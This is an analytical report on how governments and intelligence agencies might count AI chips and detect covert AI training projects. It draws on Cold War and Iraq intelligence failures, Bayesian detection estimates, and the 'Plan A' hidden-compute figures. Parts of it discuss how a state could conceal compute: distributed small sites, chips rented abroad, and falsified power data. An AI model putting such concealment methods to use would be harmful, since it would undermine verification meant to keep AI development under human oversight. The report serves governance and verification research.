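American agencies probably have the widest reach, but most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, where they are least free to collect. Executive Order 12333, which has set the basic rules for American intelligence since 1981, restricts collection on "US persons". These include citizens and most companies incorporated in the United States, such as Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Agencies may collect information about US persons only for certain purposes and under procedures approved by the attorney general. The Senate bill would tighten these limits by defining intelligence as only foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and by barring the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting on US persons.

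About 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States, according to Epoch AI. Even perfect intelligence on foreign compute would therefore cover little more than a quarter of the world total. Data on the rest would have to come from civilian authorities, such as the Commerce Department for chip sales and energy regulators for electricity use. The US government began to build a domestic reporting system in January 2024, when it used the Defense Production Act to gather information privately from AI developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it.

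China has a similar division, with its industry ministry counting domestic compute and its intelligence services looking abroad. Getting a world total would mean adding each government's figures for its own country to another government's estimates of everyone else, and rivals would have little reason to trust each other's self-reported figures. They would also need to agree on what to count. Chinese companies rent roughly a million H100e abroad, which an American analyst might assign to China and a Malaysian official to Malaysia.

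*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that intelligence agencies and domestic police search for chips together, while the United States and China each verify compliance independently. Police would be essential because the plan prohibits clusters of more than 16 H100e outside monitored sites, and foreign intelligence agencies could not reliably find 17 H100s in an office basement.

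There is almost no public information about whether British or European intelligence services count foreign compute. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so the intelligence it collects may contribute to American estimates. The European Union has no spy service of its own and relies on its member states for intelligence.

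More is publicly known about China's opportunities to spy than about what its intelligence services do. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that China can spy on American AI more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese AI. Security at American AI laboratories is lax, and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies must assist their government, which also faces fewer limits on watching its own people for signs of espionage. The United States has a partial advantage because many Chinese developers publish their models. China has another advantage in counting compute, which Arnold does not discuss, because American permits, company filings and satellite studies already reveal much of what its spies would need to find out.

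### Arnold's argument about deterrence

Some strategists would rely on intelligence to prevent a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to dominate them, and that the threat of sabotage can deter such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out what such a system requires:

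time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country needs to secretly advance beyond the permitted level of AI. Public satellite images could date the opening of Horinger's third building only to within about three months. If breakout took six months, a delay that long would use up half that time.

Arnold doubts that the United States and China can observe each other well enough. Chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress, because better algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Progress could also come too quickly for agencies to notice, and it could be spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying might also increase tension, since a rival can't easily tell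 whether a spy wants to monitor its research or steal it.

Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence and ordering sabotage. Or they might miss a new model design and learn of it only after China had gained an overwhelming lead. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that great powers can clearly see the scale and speed of a rival's progress.

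Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger and that MAIM would reduce it by encouraging states to communicate and to verify each other's claims. They also think monitoring is easier than Arnold suggests, because advanced data centres are so large and hot that states can't easily put them underground, and because most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that tracking a rival's current work through espionage is far easier than predicting what an unprecedented technology will do.

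The reply is a good defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that agencies would detect a breakthrough in time. Agencies can use a building's size and heat to identify where research might be happening, but not to judge how well it is going. If they are unsure how fast research is progressing, a threat to sabotage automated research will be unreliable, whether or not MAIM is to blame for the race.

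Arnold's argument is less damaging to the narrower task of counting compute, because a new algorithm can make a forecast of AI progress wrong without changing the number of chips in a building. Chip supply may also partly explain DeepSeek's results. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the House Select Committee on China concluded that the company relied at least partly on restricted American chips. But better algorithms would make counting harder over time, because agencies would have to find smaller and smaller clusters as the compute needed for a dangerous project fell.

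## How accurately agencies have estimated concealed weapons programmes

Intelligence agencies have been estimating other governments' concealed weapons programmes since the early Cold War, and many of their old estimates are now public. In several cases, evidence from satellites, inspectors or defectors later showed what those governments actually had. American agencies once forecast roughly ten times as many missiles as the Soviet Union had, and for years they missed most of a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. But Western and Israeli agencies found a secret reactor and a secret enrichment plant before either was running. The known cases probably make the agencies look more accurate than they were, because they exclude any programme that was never discovered.

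### The missile gap

When the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that would expose American bomber bases to surprise attack. That November, the official American estimate allowed for 500 operational Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of where the number came from. The agencies had previously forecast about 500 long-range bombers, the number they thought Moscow needed to destroy its American targets. When the bombers failed to appear, Air Force analysts used the same number for ICBMs.

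The bomber forecast had collapsed because CIA economists used photographs of the aircraft's tail numbers to work out how many bombers the Fili aircraft factory in Moscow was actually making. The Air Force had estimated how many the factory could make from its floor space, assuming two shifts of workers and batches of ten aircraft. The tail numbers in the photographs ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, so the economists concluded that the factory was making batches of five.

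The missile forecasts lasted longer. This table shows how many ICBM launchers each group expected the Soviet Union to have in mid-1961. The main figure for September 1961 instead refers to the launchers in place at that time.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | between the other two | about 200 | about 50 |
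| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | about 50 | 10 to 25 |

The February 1960 figures come from the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The lowest estimate from any board member was about 140, which was more than five times too high. In August the agencies conceded in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that they had no direct evidence of the production rate and could not positively identify any launch site outside the test range. They relied partly on Soviet motives and tried to calculate how many missiles Moscow would need to knock out American bomber bases, but admitted that the answer varied too much with the assumptions to be reliable.

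Budgets influenced the disagreement. The Air Force gave the highest figures, and a large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy, which competed for the same money, gave the lowest. Their figures were the closest to the truth, but few people at the CIA took them seriously, partly because the motive was so obvious. Politicians also used the numbers for their own purposes. Senator Stuart Symington, who hoped to run for president, heard from an executive at Convair, a maker of American ICBMs, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a later defence of the agency's record, accepted that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it.

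Analysts corrected the error with the help of satellite photographs and a spy. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and the British, reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. Analysts did not accept his word alone, but photographs taken that summer supported it.

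By September, according to *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and had found five confirmed or possible complexes. If sites were equally common in the areas they had not searched, a rough total would be:

likely total = sites found ÷ share of the likely area searched

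That gives fewer than ten complexes, some still under construction. Even the estimate of 10 to 25 launchers was probably too high, since Bird and Bird write that the Soviet Union deployed its first ICBM at only one operational location.

The same agencies were right about shorter-range missiles. In February 1960 they forecast 250 medium-range launchers for mid-1961, and in September 1961 they estimated 250 to 300. They had much more evidence for these missiles, including frequent test flights and signs of production, training and deployment. Estimates about the same country in the same year can therefore differ greatly in quality, depending on what analysts have been able to observe.

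### The Soviet biological weapons programme

American agencies underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* reports that in 1969 the CIA believed the Soviet military was sceptical of such weapons. Two years later Soviet leaders ordered a major expansion, and in 1972 they signed a treaty banning the weapons. In 1973 they set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that made medicines and veterinary products as cover. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 staff.

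Western agencies noticed parts of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency used reports from four Soviet informants to describe the leak as a military accident. American analysts later identified at least seven military facilities and suspected genetic engineering. But Doug MacEachin, the CIA's head of arms control, felt these estimates lacked credibility because they "went beyond the evidence too many times".

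Analysts also expected the Soviet Union to behave as their own countries did. German wartime files had identified Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea, as a biological test site, and photographs from 1957 showed military buildings and tight security there. In a 1965 report, American analysts nevertheless declined to call the island a biological test site, partly because its test grids looked unlike American ones. British and American officials also assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would have no use for biological weapons.

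Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, corrected that assumption when he defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, brought far more detail to the United States in 1992. Even then, one American military scientist dismissed Alibek's account of engineered pathogens as "sheer fantasy". Documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders had meanwhile discussed how to maintain the cover-up.

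The agencies may have known more than the public record suggests. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, an unknown number of CIA reports are still classified, and historians have not seen them. But those reports probably don't describe the whole programme, given how much Pasechnik's revelations surprised British and American officials.

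### Iraq in 1991 and 2002

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies knew that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons but greatly underestimated how much it had built. The US Air Force's later survey of the war found that planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began, while UN inspectors eventually identified more than twenty. Iraq had been enriching uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had largely abandoned after the Second World War. A defector and the inspectors revealed the enrichment work after the fighting ended.

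Before the bombing, the CIA correctly believed that Iraq had filled bombs with anthrax and botulinum toxin, but it did not know where they were. Aircraft hit 19 storage bunkers, but Iraq had put the weapons elsewhere. They also destroyed a baby milk factory that had no part in the biological weapons programme. Analysts had correctly identified the research centre at Salman Pak, but overlooked the biological work at a known chemical weapons plant. They also missed Al Hakam, the main production site, although it was isolated in the desert and heavily guarded. Smithson adds that another production site, the Al Daura vaccine plant, escaped because it was a known civilian facility with little visible security.

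These failures made analysts determined not to be fooled again. In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile laboratories to make them, and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the invasion, searchers found no such stockpiles or laboratories, and no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements, according to the Arms Control Association. The commission found that almost the only thing they had got right was that some Iraqi missiles exceeded the UN's range limit.

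Nearly everything the agencies believed about the mobile laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. His story fitted what CIA analysts already believed, whereas Alibek's true account had contradicted what his listeners believed. The British government's claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes also rested on a single uncorroborated source.

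The nuclear judgement relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as Iraqi deception. They counted the attempted purchase as evidence of a weapons programme, even though Iraq was at least as likely to want such tubes without one.

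According to the WMD Commission, analysts began with a reasonable suspicion that Iraq had weapons, but came to presume it did and wanted proof that it didn't. The Commission put more blame on this presumption than on political pressure, which it did not find had changed the analysts' judgements. Political demand still affected how governments used the estimates, because leaders making a case for war had little reason to emphasise doubts.

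### Two nuclear plants found before they were running

Syria built a secret reactor with North Korean help in the desert near the Euphrates and hid its shape inside a plain square building. American analysts had noticed the building by 2006 but could not identify it until spring 2007, when Israel gave them photographs of the interior that showed a design like that of North Korea's own reactor. Israel bombed the site that September, before the reactor had started. American officials later said they had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel.

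Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, a few days after Iran had told the IAEA about it by letter. American officials said they had followed the project for years. The plant was to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, far fewer than Iran planned for its known plant at Natanz, and it did not begin enriching uranium until about two years after it was revealed. Images could show the tunnelling but not its purpose, so the agencies must have had other evidence, most of which is still secret.

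Baker (2023) reviewed the wider record of nuclear verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He found that international inspections designed mainly for declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The states involved, however, either gave up their programmes or were discovered before they had a weapon. He knows of no major failures by the stronger systems that replaced those inspections. As with the agencies' record, this leaves out any failures that were never discovered, and the later systems faced few serious attempts at cheating.

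### What made programmes countable

Agencies did best when a programme needed large, unusual structures that took years to build. The first Soviet ICBM was bulky and needed extensive support equipment, so analysts could limit much of their search to areas near railways. American officials also counted its test flights, and had recorded six by August 1958. Experience at Convair, an American missile maker, suggested that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so an executive there concluded that the CIA must have missed some. The CIA eventually concluded, correctly, that its forecast of Soviet missiles was too high.

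For smaller or better disguised programmes, insiders and suppliers were more useful than photographs. A defector can explain what a building is for, but agencies cannot control when one will appear, and they need independent evidence to tell a truthful source like Pasechnik from a fabricator like Curveball. Foreign suppliers keep records that the hiding government cannot destroy. In 1988, Iraq bought about 40 tons of growth medium, the nutrients used to culture bacteria, from the British company Oxoid. The health ministry was the official buyer, but the weapons scientists received the shipment.

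Analysts raised false alarms when they used assumptions in place of missing observations. They assumed that a rival was building as many weapons as it could use or its factories could make, or they accepted a single source because the story was plausible. Fear of missing a threat encouraged both errors, and so did institutions that would benefit from a high estimate.

### How AI compute compares

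AI compute is easier to count than most of these weapons when it leaves the factory, and harder to count afterwards.

| Feature | Past weapons programmes | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Closed factories at home, sometimes with foreign supplies | Few plants, and many foreign sales records |
| Smallest useful site | Large for missiles and reactors, small for germs | A few racks, though large clusters need many megawatts |
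| Time to build | Usually years | Up to years for a building, weeks to install chips |
| Telltale signs | Test flights or nuclear material, but few for germs | Power use and heat, as at any data centre |
| Civilian uses | None for ICBMs, many for fermenters | Many |

Nvidia and its server makers have sales records for most of the foreign chips that China has bought, whereas no outsider had such records for Soviet missiles. Huawei's own production is more like the Fili factory's, because outsiders have to estimate it from capacity and yield, and they can't photograph the serial numbers on its chips from the street. The lowest published estimate of Huawei's output comes from the US Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and has an interest in a low figure because it suggests that they are working. That interest justifies examining the estimate closely, but the Army and Navy's success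 in 1960 suggests that it shouldn't be dismissed.

Large clusters need good electricity connections, much as the first ICBMs needed railways. A covert project would be easier to find if it had to use Chinese chips, which use about two and a half times as much power as Nvidia's for the same work. But an owner can spread chips across many ordinary buildings and still use them for some work, which is impossible with a reactor or a missile.

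Biological weapons programmes are the closest precedent for concealed AI computing, because both use equipment that has ordinary civilian uses. Chips emit no radiation, and training runs produce no shock waves like those that sensors detect from nuclear tests. Power use and heat reveal a data centre, but thousands of innocent sites show the same signs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of a country's 1,000 data centres are working on a covert project, and that unusual security is visible at 90% of covert sites and 5% of the others. Analysts who flagged every site with unusual security would flag four or five covert sites and about 50 innocent ones, so only about one flagged site in 12 would be covert. The more civilian data centres a country has, the more of them will look suspicious.

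Even a correctly identified site may not be used to break any rule. The United States was unsure whether Syria's reactor was part of a weapons programme, and a data centre's purpose can be even less certain because it can change quickly. An Iraqi technician claimed that a pesticide production line at Al Hakam could switch to anthrax within a week. A data centre could switch from running a chatbot to doing a banned training run as soon as its operators loaded different software.

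The comparison with nuclear programmes fails for rented chips, because a covert project could run entirely on computers rented abroad, which a search of the state's own territory would not find. A state could not secretly use a reactor in another country over the internet in this way.

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame. But his argument depends on inspectors having access to the chips and on verification features built into them, so it is less reassuring about agencies that have to monitor from outside.

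Slow corrections would also do more damage in estimates of AI compute. The missile gap lasted from November 1957 to September 1961, and Biopreparat operated for 16 years before Pasechnik defected. If the stock of AI compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would become more than 30 times larger during an error as long as the missile gap.

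## Calculating how much compute could stay hidden

When an agency searches a country for undeclared AI chips and finds none, analysts can calculate the probability that a covert project still exists from how good the search was and how likely a project seemed beforehand. If they also know the chance of finding projects of different sizes, they can put a limit on how large a hidden one could be. This tells them more than subtracting declared compute from an estimated total, because the error in that calculation would be larger than any plausible hidden cluster. The arithmetic is easy, but most of the inputs are guesses.

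### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a country is running a covert project. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If the project exists, their search has an 80% chance of raising an alarm. If it doesn't, there is still a 10% chance of a false alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a project after a search that raises no alarm:

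P(project, given no alarm) = (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 5%

If 1,000 countries were in the same position, 200 would have a project, and the search would miss 40 of them. Of the 800 without one, 720 would raise no alarm and 80 would raise a false one. The search would therefore raise no alarm for 760 countries, about 5% of which (40) would have a project. It would raise an alarm for 240 countries, a third of which (80) would have no project. With that error rate, an alarm justifies a closer look but not an air strike.

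The answer depends heavily on the starting figure, so two governments can read the same report and reasonably disagree about what it means. Analysts who began at 50% would be at 18% after the same search found nothing, and those who began at 5% would be at about 1%. Those who began at 95%, as many analysts effectively did about Iraq in 2002, would still be at 81%.

To get a limit on size, analysts have to split the 20% across possible project sizes, because big sites are easier to find. This table uses the example's overall figures.

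| Size of project (H100e) | Probability before | Chance of an alarm | Probability after a clean search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | 10% | 98% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 6% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Under 10,000 | 4% | 35% | 3.4% |
| Any size | 20% | 80% | 5.3% |

The verifier could now report 98% confidence that no covert project above 10,000 H100e exists. Small projects were initially the least likely, but they make up almost two-thirds of the remaining risk.

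Published work gives this general pattern some support. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that sites of 10,000 H100e, which draw about 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Part of their evidence is a test of software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. If a state is actively hiding its sites, they don't think anyone can rule out one of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. Scher and colleagues also describe sites above 100,000 H100e as hard to hide, but they say that showing a country has no secret project on undeclared chips is a significant challenge.

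The 80% in the middle row is therefore optimistic for a determined state. Lowering it to 40% would reduce the verifier's confidence from 98% to 95%. The drop is small because the invented prior put only 6% on projects of that size.

### Combining several methods

Verifiers would use more than one method. Suppose satellite images and human sources each have a 60% chance of revealing a project. The chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they have an 84% chance of success. This holds only if their failures are independent. In general:

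chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

The combined detection rate is 72% if human sources fail in 70% of the cases that satellites miss, and 60%, the same as for satellites alone, if they fail in all of them.

Searches tend to miss the same projects because some projects are harder to find by any method. If the verifier repeats the search a year later and again finds nothing, applying the same 80% and 10% a second time lowers the probability of a project to 1.2%. But most of the projects that escaped the first search are small, and these will probably escape the second. Working through the table above row by row gives 2.9%, more than twice as much.

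Methods can also depend on each other directly. Analysts often point a satellite at a place because an informant or a document mentioned it, so if the informant never comes forward, there may be no useful image either. A government that is good at keeping secrets will also have fewer defectors, careless emails and revealing contracts.

False alarms accumulate as well. If two independent methods each have a 10% false-alarm rate and either one can trigger an investigation, 19% of countries with no hidden project will face one. Requiring alarms from both cuts that to 1%, but it also cuts the chance of catching a real project from 84% to 36%.

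Baker and colleagues rely on this kind of redundancy in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three of their scheme's six layers are checks at declared sites (chip security features, network taps and power sensors), and the other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They regard the layers as largely independent, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. That is fair at a declared data centre, since a flaw in a chip's security wouldn't affect a separate power sensor.

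Only whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence can help find a hidden site. If each had a 60% chance of finding it and the three were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 94%. But all three depend at least partly on someone who knows about the project talking or being careless, so the combined chance would be lower. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding unknown ones.

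The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that advocates a halt to frontier AI development, is more optimistic. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that its combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. That may be right for a company hiding from its own government, but the methods are much less independent when a government is hiding from a rival, because the same authorities could be running the project, policing the whistleblowers and supplying the records.

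### The Plan A estimate

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's team of forecasters released in July 2026, contains the most detailed public estimate of how much compute a state could hide. The scenario describes Plan A, which is what the team recommends governments do, not what it predicts they will do. Under Plan A, the United States and China take joint control of chip production, track down existing chips, and move them into data centres that the other side can audit. They delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan fails if one side can keep back enough chips to win on its own, so the team modelled how many China could divert.

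A supplement on covert projects estimates, with an 80% interval, that a Chinese effort begun one year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute by the time the deal started. The median is about 1.5 million H100e. A reader quotes this estimate in the comments on AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a companion post about open research questions. A team member adds that it is "before accounting for detection", so it covers what China could divert at the outset but not how long the project would then stay secret.

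The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies well and that China runs the diversion well. It also assumes that the United States gets no "unambiguous evidence of violation". That standard is demanding, because American officials might know of missing shipments, a suspicious building and a nervous informant, and be two-thirds sure of a violation, without meeting it. A government willing to act on weaker evidence could keep the diversion smaller, but it would also accuse innocent parties more often.

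If sales of computing capacity keep doubling every nine months, about 60% of all the capacity sold up to any given time will have been sold in the previous year. A one-year head start would therefore cover most of the total. Starting earlier would add less, because older chips would make up a smaller share.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, which would require the stock to grow a little more slowly than it does now. On that base, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, and the median of 0.75% is about 1.5 million. In a branch of the scenario that follows a covert Chinese project, the project has only about 500,000 H100e.

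Smuggling offers a rough comparison. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which is close to the Plan A interval in absolute terms. But that was 1.5 to 8% of the 20 million H100e the industry had sold, a much higher share than in Plan A. The Plan A share is low mainly because the legal stock grows so large, not because the forecasters expect diversion to become rare. Most smuggled chips probably serve ordinary businesses, which might declare them under a deal, but a state could also hold back part of its own factories' output, which outsiders estimate badly. The upper end of the Plan A range, 1.4%, does not look too high.

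AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and still have "substantial uncertainty". An 80% interval also leaves a one-in-five chance that the true value is outside it.

### Reconciling it with the 98.5% figure

Many readers saw a simpler version of the estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario. The post says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips and would have to worry about the other 1.5%.

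The 1.5% looks like the upper end of the 80% interval, rounded up from 1.4%. It is therefore closer to a bad case than to a best guess. The post also changes what the percentage refers to. It first applies the 98.5% to all existing chips, and later to China's chips. About 10% of the world's AI compute has landed in China, so if that share still held in 2029, the two versions would differ tenfold:

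1.5% of the world's 200 million H100e = 3 million H100e

1.5% of China's 20 million H100e = 300,000 H100e

The supplement's figures refer to world compute, so a project at the top of the interval would have 14% of China's compute, and one at the median would have 7.5%. A promise that the United States could audit "at least 98.5% of China's chips" is much stronger than anything the supplement supports.

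In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in "large, declarable" data centres. This is a third quantity, the share of compute in large sites that owners could declare. A verifier would still have to check that they had declared them.

All of these figures are far above what outsiders can do today. Using Epoch AI's ownership data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (apparently in H100 equivalents), or 78%, as traceable to a company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million, or 5% of the stock, unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Reducing that share from 5% to 1.5% would require the manufacturers' customer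 records and two governments that both wanted the search to succeed, as Plan A assumes.

### How dangerous the hidden share would be

How much a hidden 1% matters depends on how fast a small project could advance. AI Futures Project guesses that cutting research compute tenfold would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same pattern continued for larger cuts, the slowdown would be:

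slowdown = (legal research compute ÷ hidden compute)^0.78

The exponent is log10(6), which means that a tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold. The scenario devotes roughly half of its 200 million H100e to AI research, so a hidden project with 1.5 million would have 67 times less compute and move about 26 times more slowly. An intelligence explosion that took six months with all the legal compute would take the hidden project 13 years. This is consistent with Astral Codex Ten's estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But at the low end of the team's interval, the slowdown is only tenfold, so the project would take five years and finish well before 2040.

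The calculation also holds the quality of algorithms fixed, which is the basis for most of the technical criticism. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter argues that researchers will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centres would then protect nobody. Another points out that 1.5 million H100e may be equivalent to at least a million human brains, assuming the common but very uncertain estimate that a brain performs about a petaflop per second.

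The team agrees that algorithms spread to covert projects, so Plan A slows algorithmic research and lets legal compute grow. New chips go to monitored sites, and the hidden share matters less over time. Defenders of the plan say that most algorithmic progress needs large experiments, which a hidden project couldn't run. One of them estimates that about 90% of progress depends on such experiments, but gives no evidence. If the figure is much lower, the plan may not work, and the team lists this among the questions it most wants others to study.

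The alternative is to limit chips and let algorithms improve. AI Futures Project considers this version easier to enforce and competitive with its own plan. It would also address an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the original plan's growing stock of legal compute "dry tinder" because governments could quickly turn it to dangerous research if the deal collapsed. However, with fewer chips in the world, the same number of hidden chips would be a larger share of the total.

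Other critics doubt that the size of the hidden share would decide the matter. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but not why it should keep accepting the rule as its leaders and relative power change. He also objects to calling the plan trustless, since each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of what it owns. A false first declaration is indeed the main danger in the year before a deal, and the 0.1 to 1.4% estimate is an attempt to measure that danger.

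Commenters also disagree about whether anyone would try. Some think governments frightened enough of AI to sign such an agreement would be too frightened to cheat on it. Others reply that fear would only lead the two sides to agree on a lower limit, and each could still gain by secretly going slightly above it. The second argument is more convincing for a small violation than for a large one. A government that expected superintelligence to escape its control would gain little from building it first, but it might well want a somewhat better system for cyberattacks.

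### Why ever smaller projects would matter

A limit on size is only reassuring if projects below the limit are harmless, and two trends work against that. Chips do more work per watt, by a factor of about 1.6 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Better algorithms also need less computation for the same result. The power a site needs to reach a given capability therefore falls:

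power needed after t years = power needed now ÷ (h × a)^t

Here h and a are the factors by which chip efficiency and algorithmic efficiency improve each year. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses 3 for the current value of a, and 1.5 for a world in which an agreement restricts AI research. With h at 1.6 and a at 3, a project that needs 100 megawatts today would need about 4 in two years. It would shrink from a size that satellites detect easily to one they often miss.

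An agreement would slow this considerably. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a covert project would have only the chips it started with, so h would be 1. With a at 1.5, the 100 megawatts would fall only to 44 in two years. The hidden chips would also wear out. Tracking new production therefore helps keep old chips findable, although it doesn't locate them.

The smaller a data centre can be and still matter, the more innocent sites look like it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They conclude that finding hidden capacity will become impractical sooner than monitoring known chips or controlling new ones.

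A project can also divide its work among many sites. In distributed training, separate clusters each train a copy of the same model and exchange updates from time to time. No single site then has to be large. Yet every extra site is another place where an inspector might turn up, and each needs electricians, technicians and an internet provider. If 400 people knew enough to be suspicious and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 98%. With 50 people it would be 39%. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that people decide independently, which they might not under a government that punishes informants.)

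Random inspections benefit from the same effect. The calculation is the same as for sampling chips from a factory's list, except that inspectors sample from all the premises that could contain part of the project. Parshall applies this to the United States, using electricity data to narrow down where chips could be. If a training run of 10^26 operations were split among about 130 small sites, inspectors would have some 235,000 places to consider. Around 2,650 random inspections a year for two years would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one of the sites. The American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so this would be affordable.

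Smaller violations are much harder to catch. The next table uses assumptions less favourable to the inspector and shows the inspections needed each year.

| Operations in the training run | 90% chance of detection | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 621 | 804 | 1,220 |
| 10^26 | 5,350 | 6,748 | 9,780 |
| 10^25 | 33,142 | 39,966 | 52,943 |

Each tenfold drop in the size of the run multiplies the work by five to nine. At 10^25 operations, the programme would be larger than all American workplace inspection. If algorithms improved threefold a year, then in about two years a run of 10^25 operations would achieve what takes 10^26 today.

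These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. If half of such visits failed, the figures would roughly double. They also assume that nobody has falsified the electricity data, which is reasonable when the American government is looking for a private company, but a state running its own covert project would control the meters. Parshall's result is good evidence that governments could police their own territory, but much weaker evidence about whether rivals could verify each other.

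### How much doubt to accept

Nothing in the mathematics picks out 95% as the right target. Parshall calls the choice "largely a political decision" and suggests basing it on what a potential cheater stands to gain. Cheating pays, for a government that weighs only these two things, if:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

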